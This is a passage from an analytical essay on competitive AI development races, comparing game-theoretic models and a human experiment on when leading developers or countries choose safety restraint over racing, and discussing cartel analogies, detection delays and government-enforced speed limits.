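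In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. Once the leader reaches the threshold, it advances only as fast as safety does, and both firms keep to that pace after the follower catches up. The leader therefore gives up its entire lead. Unless the risk is very high, it will do this only if it expects the follower to slow down in turn. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader earns 0.340 relative to its initial profit if it waits for a rival that never slows down, and 0.345 if it races from the start.

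Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g a restrained firm's speed of progress as a fraction of full speed. When both firms race, their profits grow faster than under mutual restraint by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard of disaster is below this difference, lasting restraint is impossible. A firm's own racing adds (1 − g)α to its profit growth. If the hazard is above this amount, the leader slows down even if its rival never does. Between these two limits, racing and restraint are both equilibria.

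Suppose that racing would double a firm's profit every year if its rival stood still, that a rival's progress matters half as much as the firm's own, and that safety advances at half of full speed. The table applies the model to a leader whose capabilities have just reached the safety threshold, assuming a constant hazard above it.

| Yearly chance of disaster above the threshold | What the leader does when restraint by both firms is expected |
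|---|---|
| Below 16% | Races |
| 19% | Waits if its profit is at most about 1.1 times its follower's |
| 27% | Waits if its profit is at most about 2.4 times its follower's |
| Above 29% | Waits however far ahead it is |

At intermediate risk, a larger lead therefore makes the leader less willing to slow down, because it would have more to give up and longer to wait. (The two middle rows use the relatively high discount rate from Fudenberg and Koh's examples. A more patient leader would wait even with a larger lead.) If capabilities have already moved far beyond the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing in any case.

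The evidence from people is more favourable to a leader's restraint, but weak. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the decisions of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a participant chose Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company that had moved furthest won 100 points. The winner could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

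Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum of 60% as with 90%, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered prediction. In later exploratory analysis, they found that a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just done so. When both had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered those odds by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but this effect was not significant in a similar analysis that left out first-round choices. They found no such effect among leaders who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

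Under the rules, followers also had good reason to take risks, since a company that lost the race could not suffer a setback. Even a tiny lead was decisive. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a participant who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe could expect about 103 points, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. Choosing Unsafe once is much like slightly undercutting a rival in a simple Bertrand market. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to language models and to races with more than two companies, and reports that the language models followed more extreme policies than people did.

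*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case that a lead helps sustain restraint. In its model, two countries either race towards superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it safe. The pressure to race is strongest when they are nearly level. A country that is far ahead can pause and still expect to win, although the one behind may then race to try to overtake it.

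In a hypothetical example, winning is worth 1, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe reduces each country's payoff by C. If the countries are level, each wins half the time when both make the same choice, but only 20% of the time when it alone pauses. If one has a clear lead, it wins 99% of the time when both make the same choice and 95% when it alone pauses.

| | Each of two level countries | Clear leader | Its follower |
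|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the other pauses | If C is above 1.5 | Always | If C is above 4.3 |
| Pauses even if the other races | If C is above 7.5 | Always | – |

The leader is more willing to pause than an evenly matched country would be, and the follower is less willing. But the follower's refusal to pause does little harm here, because the follower wins only 5% of the time. If C is 1, two evenly matched countries both race, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. With a clear leader, only the follower races, and the chance is 5% of 15%, or 0.75%.

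The two models differ mainly in what a leader gives up by slowing down. The leader in Roussel and colleagues' model can pause and probably still win, while the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model waits until its rival has caught up. What a real company would give up depends on how long its lead is compared with the delay that safety requires. If developers need the extra year or two that Amodei suggests, a lead of a few months would be too short.

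Amodei also says that a leading company can more easily persuade others to copy its safety practices, but that staying in front speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He adds that coordination would let companies slow down without losing commercial advantage. That may be true for the leader, but its followers would be giving up their chance to overtake it.

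### Where the analogy fails

Rivals in a repeated market can punish a firm that cheats, but an AI race may end with one developer so far ahead that the others can no longer punish it. The threat of punishment would then fail near the end of the race, as it does in the last period of an experiment when players know it is the last. Gan's results depend strongly on how decisive a head start is. When a head start matters half as much, racing labs use 8% of their computing power for capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. When it matters twice as much, they use 95% and the chance rises to 81%.

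The firms in most of the experiments also kept the same costs or capacities throughout, whereas an AI developer's position can change within months. If developers expect a follower to take the lead soon, that follower has more reason to refuse a freeze and the leader has more reason to accept one. Experiments with fixed roles cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

Research progress is also harder to observe than prices. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where rivals see a new model only after a delay. At intermediate risk, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival finds out. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay if they can report what they see to other companies or to a government. Evaluators who report only to the company they work in would be little help against cheating.

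When a cartel collapses, its members lose profit, but a catastrophe could destroy AI companies. This shared danger should make restraint easier. In Gan's model, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12% when speed brings no reward. The effect is much weaker in a race, because each lab counts only its own share of the harm but keeps the whole benefit of a head start. The shared danger also does little to restrain a developer that believes the danger is small.

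The role of governments may be the most important difference. Illegal cartels have to hide from governments, but AI companies can ask governments to enforce a limit. Large oil producers in Texas once did this, though the resulting quotas favoured their smaller rivals. An enforced speed limit would largely solve the problem of cheating within a country, but regulators would still have to choose between rules that treat leaders and followers differently. A limit that froze the current ranking would also protect the leader from competition, which critics of the 2026 proposals suspect is what the companies want.
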